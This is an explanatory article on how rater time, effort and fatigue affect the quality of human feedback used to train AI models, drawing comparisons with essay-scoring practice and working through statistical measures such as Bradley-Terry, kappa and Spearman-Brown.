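# Rater Burden and the Quality of Human Feedback in AI Training

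## What raters do when they give feedback, and what it costs them

In AI training, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's outputs. Developers use these judgements to train the model toward outputs that people favour. The people who judge are called raters, annotators or labellers. Some work for data companies, some take small paid jobs on crowdsourcing sites, and some are ordinary users who tap a thumbs-up. Testing organisations have also long employed raters to score essays and other exam answers that can't be marked with an answer key.

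Rating AI answers and scoring essays both require careful judgements, which take time and attention, and employers need a great many of them. Rater burden is the time and mental effort that raters put into this work and the fatigue it causes them. A common argument is that this burden leads AI developers to collect quick, coarse judgements, such as "answer A is better than answer B", and that their models are worse as a result. Research on essay scoring is relevant to this argument because examiners have to choose between giving one quick score and several slower ones.

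### Two raters at work

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why calendars have leap years, and a rater sees two replies side by side. Answer A is correct but rather thin. It explains in two sentences that the Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to circle the Sun, so the calendar gains a day every four years. Answer B takes four paragraphs. It explains how the seasons would drift through the calendar without the extra day, then describes the special rule for century years and wrongly gives 1900 as an example of a leap year. A century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

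The rater reads the question and both answers, then checks them, which requires knowing the century rule or looking it up. A rater who skips this step will probably prefer B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar finding: people judging language models tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to judge without outside help. A rater who does catch the error still has to decide whether one false sentence outweighs several good paragraphs. The rater then records the decision with a click, which captures none of the reasoning.

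The exam rater uses a different screen but does much the same work. A fifteen-year-old has written a page on whether schools should ban phones. The argument is lively and uses real examples, but the paragraphs wander and every third sentence has a grammatical slip. The rater reads it once, compares it with the scoring guide and some sample essays, hesitates between a 3 and a 4 on a six-point scale, and enters a 4. An opinion piece in Education Week (2014), citing a 2004 newspaper report, put the expected pace at about 15 essays an hour, or four minutes each. A blog post, TOEFL Resources' *scoring essays on a ipad vs a desktop computer*, describes a study by Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, in which raters scored 20 essays in an hour. Both figures are second-hand, but they are close.

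### From clicks to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using such clicks to change a model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps.

1. The developer samples outputs from the model and collects human judgements of them.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those judgements. This is a separate model that takes an output and returns a number, and training adjusts it until its numbers match the raters' choices as closely as possible.
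3. The language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

Raters see few of the outputs in the last step, but the reward model scores all of them, and everything it learned from the raters' clicks, including their oversights, affects each score. Some newer methods train the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, but the rater's job is the same.

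Raters can give their judgement in several formats. Here is what a rater who caught the mistake about 1900 might record in each.

| Format | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Vote | Thumbs down on B |
| Comparison | A is better than B |
| Graded comparison | A is slightly better: 2 on a scale from 1 (A much better) to 5 (B much better) |
| Ranking | With a third, worse answer C on the screen: A, then B, then C |
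| Rating | A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 3 |
| Marked passages | In B, a "dislike" on the sentence about 1900, with the reason "factually wrong", and a "like" on the paragraph about the seasons |
| Written comment | "B explains the seasons well, but 1900 was not a leap year. Fix that and B is the better answer." |

When a rater chooses response A but would prefer B if someone corrected one sentence, only a written comment records that. The comparison alone is equally consistent with a preference for accuracy and a preference for short answers. Kaufmann and colleagues report that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to confusing such preferences because each label contains so little information.

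The formats also differ in what they require of the rater. According to the same survey, it is hard to stay consistent when rating answers one at a time, because the rater has nothing to measure each answer against, while a comparison provides a second answer as a reference. A ranking gives the developer more information than a comparison but is harder to do. Feedback on small pieces of an output is easier for a model to learn from but tedious to give. Developers do not always use the detail they collect. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, describes early work at Anthropic in which raters placed each preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers kept only which answer was preferred when training the reward model, after the raters had already done the extra work.

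Comparisons become scores through the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a rater picking A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

With $\beta$ set to 1, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing A if both answers have the same score, a 73% chance if A scores one point higher, and an 88% chance if A scores two points higher. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every answer changes nothing, and a comparison cannot show that both answers were bad.

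The factor $\beta$ represents how dependable the rater is. A two-point gap at $\beta = 0.5$ yields the same 73% as a one-point gap at $\beta = 1$, so a careless rater judging a large difference can leave the same record as a careful rater judging a small one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common version with a separate $\beta$ for each rater. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a rater's $\beta$ may shift with fatigue, and that there is no practical way to estimate it for most tasks.

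A deeper limit is that the formula treats errors as random, and more frequent when two answers are close. But a hurried rater who never checks facts will consistently pick B, the leap-year answer with the mistake, so the reward model learns a confident preference for it.

### How testing organisations score a large exam

Exam raters work under much more elaborate procedures, most of which exist to catch the problem just described. One example is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the recurring American survey of what pupils know. Its raters score more than three million written responses in a typical year, according to the New Hampshire Department of Education's *How does NAEP reliably score and process millions of student-composed responses?*.

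The work starts with a rubric, which describes what a response must do to earn each score. Specialists then choose training and test sets from sample responses, 200 for each NAEP question according to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the survey. Raters study the rubric, score practice papers and discuss why each paper deserves its score, then take a test. Under NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008), a rater must score two sets of 10 to 12 papers and match the expert score exactly on 90% of them if the scale has two points, 80% if it has three, and 70% if it has four to six. At ETS, according to McClellan's *Constructed-Response Scoring* (2010), raters repeat such a test at the start of every shift, and anyone who fails twice does not score that day.

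Supervisors keep monitoring raters once live scoring begins. They add responses that experts have already scored to the queue, where they look like any others. ETS's handbook, *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), describes one programme in which about one response in twenty was pre-scored and another in which one in ten was. Supervisors also re-read finished work; NCES's *Backreading* sets a target of at least 5% of each day's scoring. A second rater scores some responses independently. NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement* gives the share for NAEP writing as 5% or 25%, depending on the number of responses, while the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education has two people score every high school essay. Raters may also re-score papers from earlier years without knowing it, so that supervisors can detect rater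 drift, a gradual change in how strictly people score.

A holistic score is a single mark for the whole piece, like the 4 for the essay on phones. Analytic scores rate each quality separately, so the same essay might get 5 for content, 3 for organisation and 2 for grammar. According to Park's *Scoring Procedures for Assessing Writing*, holistic scoring takes one decision per essay, which is why large exams commonly use it, while analytic scoring takes longer because it requires several. But a single mark hides this unevenness, so two quite different essays can both earn a 4. Analytic scores are vulnerable to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the others. A rater who fills in five scores from one overall impression does more work but supplies hardly any more information than a single score would.

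### Agreement is not accuracy

Testing specialists judge scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in the work rather than from rater error, and people often estimate it by having two raters score the same papers. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. McClellan gives the example of measuring students' height with a tape measure, which produces very consistent readings but doesn't measure how well the students write.

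The same thing can happen with essays. Suppose two hurried raters judge four essays by length, and both score them 5, 4, 3 and 2. A panel with plenty of time then scores the same essays 3, 2, 5 and 4. The two longest essays were the weakest, but the raters agreed perfectly, so checking their agreement would not have revealed the error. McClellan writes of double scoring in general that "Raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way," which is why pre-scored responses are used.

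Kappa is the usual measure of agreement. It corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each pass half of 100 essays, they will agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. ETS uses a weighted version in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. In one programme that McCaffrey and colleagues describe, weighted kappa was usually between 0.73 and 0.83 for two raters, and between 0.78 and 0.85 for raters and the expert scores.

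Agreement figures for AI feedback look lower than those for exams. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known projects, some between raters and some between raters and researchers. If the choice were two-way and both options equally popular, those rates would give a kappa of roughly 0.26 to 0.54. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured 0.47 for choices between two long answers. These numbers are not directly comparable with the exam figures, which use a weighted kappa that gives credit for near misses. Some of the disagreement may also not be error. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a summarisation project in which the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there may be no expert score to check raters against.

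### Three costs that people often run together

Time per judgement is the easiest burden to measure, and a more detailed format does not always add much to it. CH-Wang and colleagues timed raters who compared two long answers to deliberately hard questions. A plain comparison took 419 seconds on average. The full procedure, in which raters also marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, took 455 seconds, or 9% more. The researchers attribute the small difference to careful reading and weighing, which they say already take up most of the time in a comparison. The proportions could well be different with short answers.

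Researchers mostly measure mental effort per judgement, or how hard the rater has to think, by asking raters. They commonly use a workload questionnaire called the NASA-TLX. The version in *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of medical answers, covers mental demand, physical demand, rushed pace, success, effort and frustration. Many studies average the answers into one number, which mixes effort with time pressure. *onPanda* (2026), which presents a tool for correcting model outputs word by word, reports an average workload of 3.1 out of 10 for the new tool, against 5.4 and 6.8 for two existing ones. These averages come from three raters, so they may be less useful than one rater's remark that ranking meant holding "a very long context in mind" and was "mentally taxing".

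A labelling task can take longer and still be less tiring. In *PREFAB* (2026), participants labelled their own emotions over a recorded sequence, either continuously or only in selected clips, with a preview before each clip. With the previews, labelling the clips could take 136% of the sequence's length, longer than labelling the whole sequence, but participants still found it less tiring.

Fatigue accumulates over a session or campaign, so timing a single judgement will not reveal it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) defines mental fatigue as a state that results from prolonged cognitive engagement and involves declining performance and a growing sense of effort. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of image labelling, also treats fatigue as cumulative, relating workers' accuracy to how long they had gone without a rest.

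Judgements that are easy one at a time can still exhaust raters over a long session. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants compared settings for an assistive robot two at a time. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped each session at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then, participants had completed about 41, at roughly 44 seconds each. They rated the comparisons as more burdensome on every NASA-TLX scale than describing what they wanted in their own words. One participant was so worn out that they gave the next method worse ratings too. These results contradict the usual assumption that comparisons are the easy option, although the study required an unusually large number of them.

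### The claim, link by link

Casper and colleagues warned early on that RLHF "suffers from a tradeoff between the richness and efficiency of feedback types". By their account, comparisons, the most common format, do not show how strong a preference is. Ratings show more, but demand more thought and vary more from rater to rater. Sorting outputs into categories takes little effort but fails when the right category is missing. Corrections take a lot of effort and some skill. Written comments carry a great deal of information, and the difficulty the survey identifies with them falls on engineers rather than raters, because it lies in building a reward model that can learn from loose human language.

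Their example shows what a comparison can hide. Outputs of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Outputs of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score A higher. Yet the rater's valuations of B average 4, four times those of A.

The survey calls this trade-off fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it. It classes rater mistakes caused by "limited time, attention, or care" as problems that better practice could address. It relies on other studies and does not measure the trade-off. Three years later, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treated much the same trade-off, between human effort and information gained, as central to training robots that work alongside people.

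To get from there to the claim that burden makes models worse takes four links, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Burden degrades judgements. Raters who are rushed, overloaded or tired judge less accurately than the same raters would otherwise.
2. Burden drives the choice of format. Developers ask for comparisons and votes because richer feedback would cost raters too much, and not mainly because of price, habit or what their training methods can digest.
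3. Coarse formats lose information. This has to hold for a given amount of rater time as well as label by label, since a rater may manage several quick judgements in the time of one slow one.
4. The loss reaches the model. A model trained on the coarser or more hurried feedback behaves measurably worse.

A reward model learns from thousands of judgements, so random slips by different raters partly cancel out. Shared shortcuts, like the preference for the longer leap-year answer, remain however many raters the developer hires.

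## Theory: how much a judgement tells, per label and per minute

Whether coarse feedback loses information can partly be calculated. Information theory gives the maximum information a single click can convey, and testing specialists have a century-old formula for weighing a few slow judgements against many quick ones. Both calculations depend on assumptions about how raters make mistakes, and changing those assumptions can reverse the answer.

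### Bits per label

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A vote or a comparison has two possible values, so it can carry at most 1 bit. A label with $k$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits, or 2.32 for a five-point rating and 2.58 for a ranking of three outputs. Labels reach these limits only if raters use every value equally often and never make a mistake. If raters gave 80% of outputs a thumbs-up, even error-free votes would carry only 0.72 bits each.

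Mistakes usually cost far more than that. Suppose every pair of answers has a right choice, each answer is equally likely to be it, and all raters err independently at the same rate $e$. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's raters. Under these assumptions, that implies an error rate of about 24.5%, or one label in four. The information left in each label is

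$$I = 1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

which is about 0.2 bits, a fifth of the ceiling. Lodoen and Orchard also give a figure of 76% for raters whom OpenAI had screened for agreement. That implies an error rate of 14% and 0.42 bits per label, so 13 more points of agreement double what each click carries. Asking several people about the same pair helps too. If each rater errs 24.5% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 15% of the time and a majority of five 10%.

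These figures depend on the assumptions. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, there is no right choice, and if they rely on the same shortcut, their true error rate is higher than the formula's estimate.

Ratings fall short of their ceiling as well. If true quality and rater error both follow bell curves, a score with reliability $r$ carries at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-r}$ bits about the quality of the output. At a reliability of 0.6 that is 0.66 bits, well under the 2.32 that a five-point scale allows in principle. (It isn't directly comparable with the 0.2 bits above, which concern which of two outputs is better.)

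### Asking for a number can add noise

Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher, and under the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information to it. Ratings might therefore still seem certain to be more informative than comparisons.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) showed why the argument fails for human raters. The researchers set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people per task. Some people gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two American cities. Others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. People who picked the longer of two distances were wrong 17% of the time, while comparisons derived from other people's estimates were wrong 46%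 of the time, barely better than guessing. The gap was much smaller for counting spelling mistakes (40% against 46%) and for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%, measured as disagreement because taglines have no right answer). Direct comparisons did better in all seven tasks, and people finished them sooner, though pairing the items may have left them fewer answers to give.

The inequality still holds, but it doesn't apply here because people don't compare two things by putting a number on each and subtracting. Estimating a distance in miles is a separate task from comparing two distances, and it has its own errors.

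Comparisons also avoid some errors that affect ratings. If a strict rater takes a point off everything, their scores are all too low, but their choice between A and B stays the same. Shah and colleagues point out that such biases can change over time, so a rater who grows harsher through a long afternoon will distort ratings more than comparisons. Comparisons don't protect against a tired rater who stops checking facts, because that changes which answer wins.

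Comparisons are not always the better format even when they are less noisy than ratings, because each one gives less information. Shah and colleagues worked out how far the best possible estimate could be from the true values in each format. The error shrinks at the same rate in both as judgements accumulate, so the better format depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on the number of judgements. They then estimated the true values from five raters per format. For city distances, comparisons roughly halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were about equally noisy, ratings had a very slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358). The researchers advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing. This is harder with chatbot replies than with distances, because experts may disagree about which answer is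 right.

### What disappears when only the winner counts

Some developers collect graded comparisons and then keep only the winner, as the Anthropic researchers did with their eight-point scale. Statisticians in psychology and medicine have warned against simplifying data this way for decades. Splitting normally distributed scores at the median into "high" and "low" reduces their correlation with any other variable to about 0.80 of its original value (exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}$), so a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.24. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that the loss of statistical power is typically equivalent to discarding 38% of the cases.

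*Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* notes that splitting the scale away from the middle loses more information. If raters give 90% of outputs a thumbs-up, the same calculation gives a correlation only 0.58 times the original.

Graded comparisons fit the median case well because, when answers appear in random order, strong preferences for A are as common as strong preferences for B. Keeping only the winner therefore splits the scale in the middle. Under the normal model, a developer would need about 57% more plain comparisons to get the same information. Asking how much better the winner is should therefore be worthwhile as long as it adds less than 57% to the rater's time. This assumes that raters can judge the strength of a preference as reliably as its direction and that the training method uses the reported strength.

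The Bradley-Terry model uses raters' inconsistency to recover some of the strength of preference that pairwise labels leave out. The more often answer A beats answer B, the further ahead the model places A. If raters never contradicted one another, their labels would reveal the order of the answers but not the distances between them.

For the same reason, a comparison is most informative when the two outputs are close. If A has probability $p$ of winning, the information that one comparison gives about the size of the gap is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. At a gap of two points, a comparison gives 42% as much information as it does at that peak. At four points, it gives only 7% as much, because A wins 98% of the time and the estimate depends on the few raters who pick B. However, raters may well take longest to decide between close outputs, in which case close pairs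 are not necessarily the most informative per minute.

The choice of pairs also matters because one comparison can tell us about outputs that were not in it, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, a win for B over C is also evidence that A is better than D. This works only if comparisons link the outputs. If two groups have many comparisons inside each group but only a single pair connecting them, a developer could collect plenty of labels and still know little about how the groups compare. In this case, Shah and colleagues' bound on the error grows with the cube of the number of items, whereas with well-spread comparisons it grows with the square.

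Even comparisons of well-chosen pairs don't record how much a preference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give two cases in which nearly everyone would choose the same answer. The rejected answer has an obvious spelling mistake in one case and contains dangerous medical advice in the other. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs about the same gap because it measures how consistently people choose. Preference datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair, so in practice the model has even less information.

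Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only the winners of comparisons can guarantee picking the model its developer would most prefer, however many comparisons it gets. For example, two candidate models might answer three questions. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on the first, an improvement worth 100 to the developer. Model B writes slightly better answers to the other two, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far more valuable. The winners would be the same if all three improvements were worth the same amount, and B would then be the better model. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases from the winners alone.

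This worst-case result shows that the wrong choice is possible, but not how often it happens or how bad its consequences are. The proof also assumes that raters are perfectly consistent, which removes the noise that Bradley-Terry relies on. But the pair of cases above suggests that restoring the noise wouldn't help much, because it shows how often people would choose A, not how much the choice matters.

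A proposed remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers answered this question for more than 25,000 pairs and said it took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice, far below the 57% at which the extra question would no longer be worth the added time. No money changed hands, though, and people may answer carelessly when the payment is hypothetical.

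### Counting minutes instead of labels

Richer formats nearly always look better per label, but raters' time is what runs out. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, therefore propose choosing questions by the information they yield per second:

$$R = \frac{\text{expected information from the answer}}{\text{expected time to answer}}$$

Their test case was teaching a program to tell words with positive associations from words with negative ones. They timed how long people recruited online took per answer, then used simulated raters, built from real human scores for the words, to find how many answers the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time.

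| What the rater does | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words, and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking needed 85% fewer answers than labelling but took only 42% less time, and it was slightly slower than picking one word. With longer lists, ranking ten words at a time had the highest information rate and cut learning time by more than 57%. When the researchers changed the assumed response times, choosing between two words became the best option. Their simulated raters also never tired, whereas a person might well tire after ranking ten words a few hundred times.

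Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, reaches a similar conclusion about people who correct a program's outlines of objects in images. Fewer corrections do not necessarily mean less work, so a fair test has to compare methods at equal effort.

Essays and chatbot answers take much longer to read than single words, and the rater has to read them whatever the judgement format. A comparison roughly doubles the reading unless the rater has already read both outputs for another purpose. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) notes this doubling for image captions. Reading time is also why a developer might have raters rank several outputs after reading them once.

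### A worked budget

The Spearman-Brown formula makes it possible to weigh reading time against scoring time. If one rating has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ ratings of the same essay has reliability

$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Averaging several ratings of each essay gives a more reliable score, because the raters' errors partly cancel while the real differences between essays remain. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.6, the average of two has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of three 0.82, so each extra rater adds less than the one before.

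In an invented example, a testing organisation has 12 rater-minutes for each essay. After reading the essay, a rater needs 0.3 minutes to give a holistic score, with a reliability of 0.6, or 2 minutes to give a set of analytic scores, whose total has a reliability of 0.7. A single analytic total is more reliable than a single holistic score, but the organisation can collect more holistic scores in the time available.

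| Reading time | Format | Minutes per rater | Raters per essay | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Holistic | 1.3 | 9.2 | 0.93 |
| 1 minute | Analytic | 3 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 4 minutes | Holistic | 4.3 | 2.8 | 0.81 |
| 4 minutes | Analytic | 6 | 2 | 0.82 |

Quick scoring does better with short essays because the organisation can hire more than twice as many raters per essay. With long essays, raters in both groups spend most of their time reading, so quick scoring doesn't allow enough extra raters to make up for its lower reliability. The fractional rater counts are averages over many essays. If every essay had to get the same whole number of raters, long essays would get two in either format, and analytic scoring would have a clearer advantage, 0.82 to 0.75.

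The crossover comes at about 2.8 minutes of reading, and it does not depend on the budget. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\frac{R_n}{1-R_n} = n \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}$$

The number of raters is the budget divided by the minutes each one takes, so doubling the budget doubles the right-hand side for both formats. The comparison between them therefore depends on $r/(1-r)$ per minute, including reading time. Since $r/(1-r)$ is 1.5 for the holistic score and 2.33 for the analytic one, the analytic format is better whenever it takes less than about 1.56 times as long in total.

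A coarse format therefore saves the largest share of a rater's time when the material is quick to read. In the example, it cuts the time per rater by 57% for short essays and by 28% for long ones. The saving was even smaller for the long chatbot answers in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, where marking passages added only 9% to the time of a plain comparison. If the Spearman-Brown formula applied to their labels, marking passages would only need to raise the reliability of a single judgement from 0.60 to 0.62 to make up for the extra time.

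The calculation counts only the total from analytic scoring, not the separate scores, so it understates the format's value to an organisation that wants to tell a pupil about weak grammar. It also ignores validity, so raters who all scored by length would do very well on it. And it assumes that someone averages several ratings of the same piece of work. A pupil whose future depends on one essay deserves that, but an AI developer may prefer to spend the same minutes rating new outputs and let the reward model average across them.

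### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Spearman-Brown also assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the variation in single scores reflects quality, a tenth reflects a liking for long essays that every rater shares, and four-tenths is each rater's own error. The shared liking counts as agreement, so any two raters' scores correlate at 0.6, the same reliability as for the holistic score above. The organisation averages 9.2 ratings per essay and calculates a reliability of 0.93. But only 78% of the variation in those averages reflects quality, and adding raters cannot raise that share above 83%.

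Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to the condition raters are in while they work. Their concern is distress. Raters who spend weeks on disturbing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. In their model, an answer's score depends on the rater's state $s$ as well as on the question $x$ and the answer $y$, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies within each state:

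$$P_s(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A \mid s)\,-\,r(x,B \mid s))}}$$

The reward model never sees the states, only the mixture of labels they produce. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the chance of choosing A by $\delta$, the overall chance moves from $p_0$ to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If raters' states vary at random and shift their choices in different directions, $\delta$ averages to zero, and the effect shrinks as the developer collects more labels. If the states mostly shift choices in the same direction, $f\delta$ stays the same size however many labels the developer collects.

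The model applies equally well to haste. Suppose careful raters pick the leap-year answer with the false date 20% of the time, while hurried raters pick it 80% of the time. If half the raters are hurried, the false answer wins 50% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. If 60% are hurried, the false answer wins 56%, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

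Small shifts in labels can grow during training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 20% of labels come from an altered state that adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing one answer. This raises the overall probability of choosing it from 50% to 53% and widens the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers by 0.12. In an idealised version of RLHF, this multiplies the odds of the language model producing that answer instead of the other by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

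Errors can also cluster when raters work for the same company, on the same schedule and with the same material. Survey statisticians correct for this with the Kish design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between their answers. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 48 independent ones. Clustering makes the result less certain but doesn't change $f\delta$. Hiring from more companies would therefore reduce the uncertainty from clustering, but it wouldn't correct a habit that raters everywhere share.

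Testing the reward model on judgements set aside from the same raters won't expose a bias it learned from them, because those judgements have the same bias. Testing it on responses already scored by experts can expose the bias, provided the experts had enough time to score them.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and an audit plan but no data. The values in their examples are illustrative, and they say that nobody has directly measured $\rho$ among RLHF raters. Most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive posts. The most direct test would check whether raters' preference for validating answers grows the longer they work with distressing material, but AI companies keep the necessary records private. Their proposed pilot study would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available model,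 on 200 prompts. It could show whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether raters' distress caused any differences between the stages.

### Finer ratings need better averaging

Some biases are specific to one rater and persist over time, and a developer who knows about them can correct for them. A 2 from someone who rarely goes above 3 means something different from a 2 from a generous rater. Ratings on a five-point scale contain enough information to reveal such habits, but a plain average ignores that information.

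Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, compared two ways of combining people's answers. They had 39 Thai crowdworkers use an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. Each method used the answers of a few people in one half of the group to predict the spread of answers in the other half. The first method averaged those answers and moved the result towards the typical spread. The second was a small neural network that could learn how each person tended to answer. The researchers also converted the same answers to five-point and two-point scales.

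With two-point answers the network hardly helped, needing about 17 people to match the average of 18. With five-point answers it needed about 10, or 44% fewer, and with the full 11 points it needed 54% fewer. Finer scales helped the network because it could use the exact scores. Averaging estimates how many people would give a 3 or lower by counting how many in the sample did so, and it makes no difference whether the others gave a 4 or a 5. For that estimate, a finer scale is no better than a yes-or-no question.

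Kagrecha and colleagues argue that RLHF wastes detail in the same way. Several well-known projects collected graded preferences, then reduced each one to a winner, sometimes allowing ties, before training a reward model that in effect averages the results. The researchers also tested their two methods, averaging and a neural network, on predicting which side of the scale people would choose, which is closer to what a reward model does. The network's advantage was smaller on this test: it needed 29% fewer people than averaging on the five-point scale and 36% fewer on the 11-point scale. The network also needs extra answers to learn from. In their worked example of 10,000 questions, averaging uses 200,000 ratings and the network uses 160,000, or 20% fewer.

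They tested this on a single survey, with no AI outputs and no reward model. They also made the coarser scales by merging points on the finest one, so the results don't show how much time a rater would save by answering a simpler question. Every crowdworker answered every question, so the network could learn each person's habits from a full set of answers. An RLHF dataset with one comparison per pair, from whichever rater was free, offers much less to learn from.

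## Experiments on essay rubrics: one score or several

Researchers have compared holistic and analytic scoring of essays since the 1930s. Their experiments provide real figures for reliability and scoring time, in place of the invented ones in the worked budget. Some also show how much information the separate scores add.

### How testing organisations settled on one quick score

Around 1934, ten experienced British teachers gave 75 children's essays a mark out of 100 based on general impression. For another 75 essays of similar quality, they scored ideas, vocabulary, grammar, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting separately. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, call this the first large study of true holistic scoring. The psychologist Cyril Burt found that the pooled impressions of several teachers were more reliable than one teacher's mark.

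In 1940, R. K. Robertson, the chief examiner for the county of Devon, tried pooling teachers' marks in a real exam for secondary school places. Four teachers quickly read each of about 2,500 essays and marked it on a 13-point scale, and the average became the child's score. Stephen Wiseman, who later became chief examiner, reported in 1949 that this worked better than analytic marking, which adds up separate marks for each essay. When Wiseman had marked essays analytically, he had often found that the one that was obviously best did not come top.

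Essay tests were in more serious doubt in the United States. Huddleston (1952), in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, found no sign that essay questions measured anything beyond general verbal ability, which multiple-choice questions can test more cheaply. Readers also disagreed about what good writing was. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers used nine grades, but the researchers gave them no common standard because they wanted to see how the readers differed.

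Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades. With 53 readers, a few unusual grades can produce that spread, so the correlations are more informative. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. If that is the reliability of one reader's grade, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.69 for the average of five readers' grades. Diederich and his colleagues sorted the readers into five "schools of thought", which gave particular weight to ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording.

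The College Board, which runs American college entrance tests, put a 20-minute essay back into its English Composition Test in December 1963, after a gap of 16 years. About 80,000 candidates took the test, and 145 readers scored the essays within a week. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) estimated the reliability of the readings from a sample of 125 essays. A single reading had an average reliability of 0.41. Each candidate's score was the sum of two readings, which had a reliability of 0.577, almost exactly what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.80 would have required six readings.

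The average reliability of 0.41 includes the last day, when reliability was only 0.26. The researchers suggest that readers relaxed that day because the end was near. At 0.26, two readings combined are about as reliable as one reading was on average.

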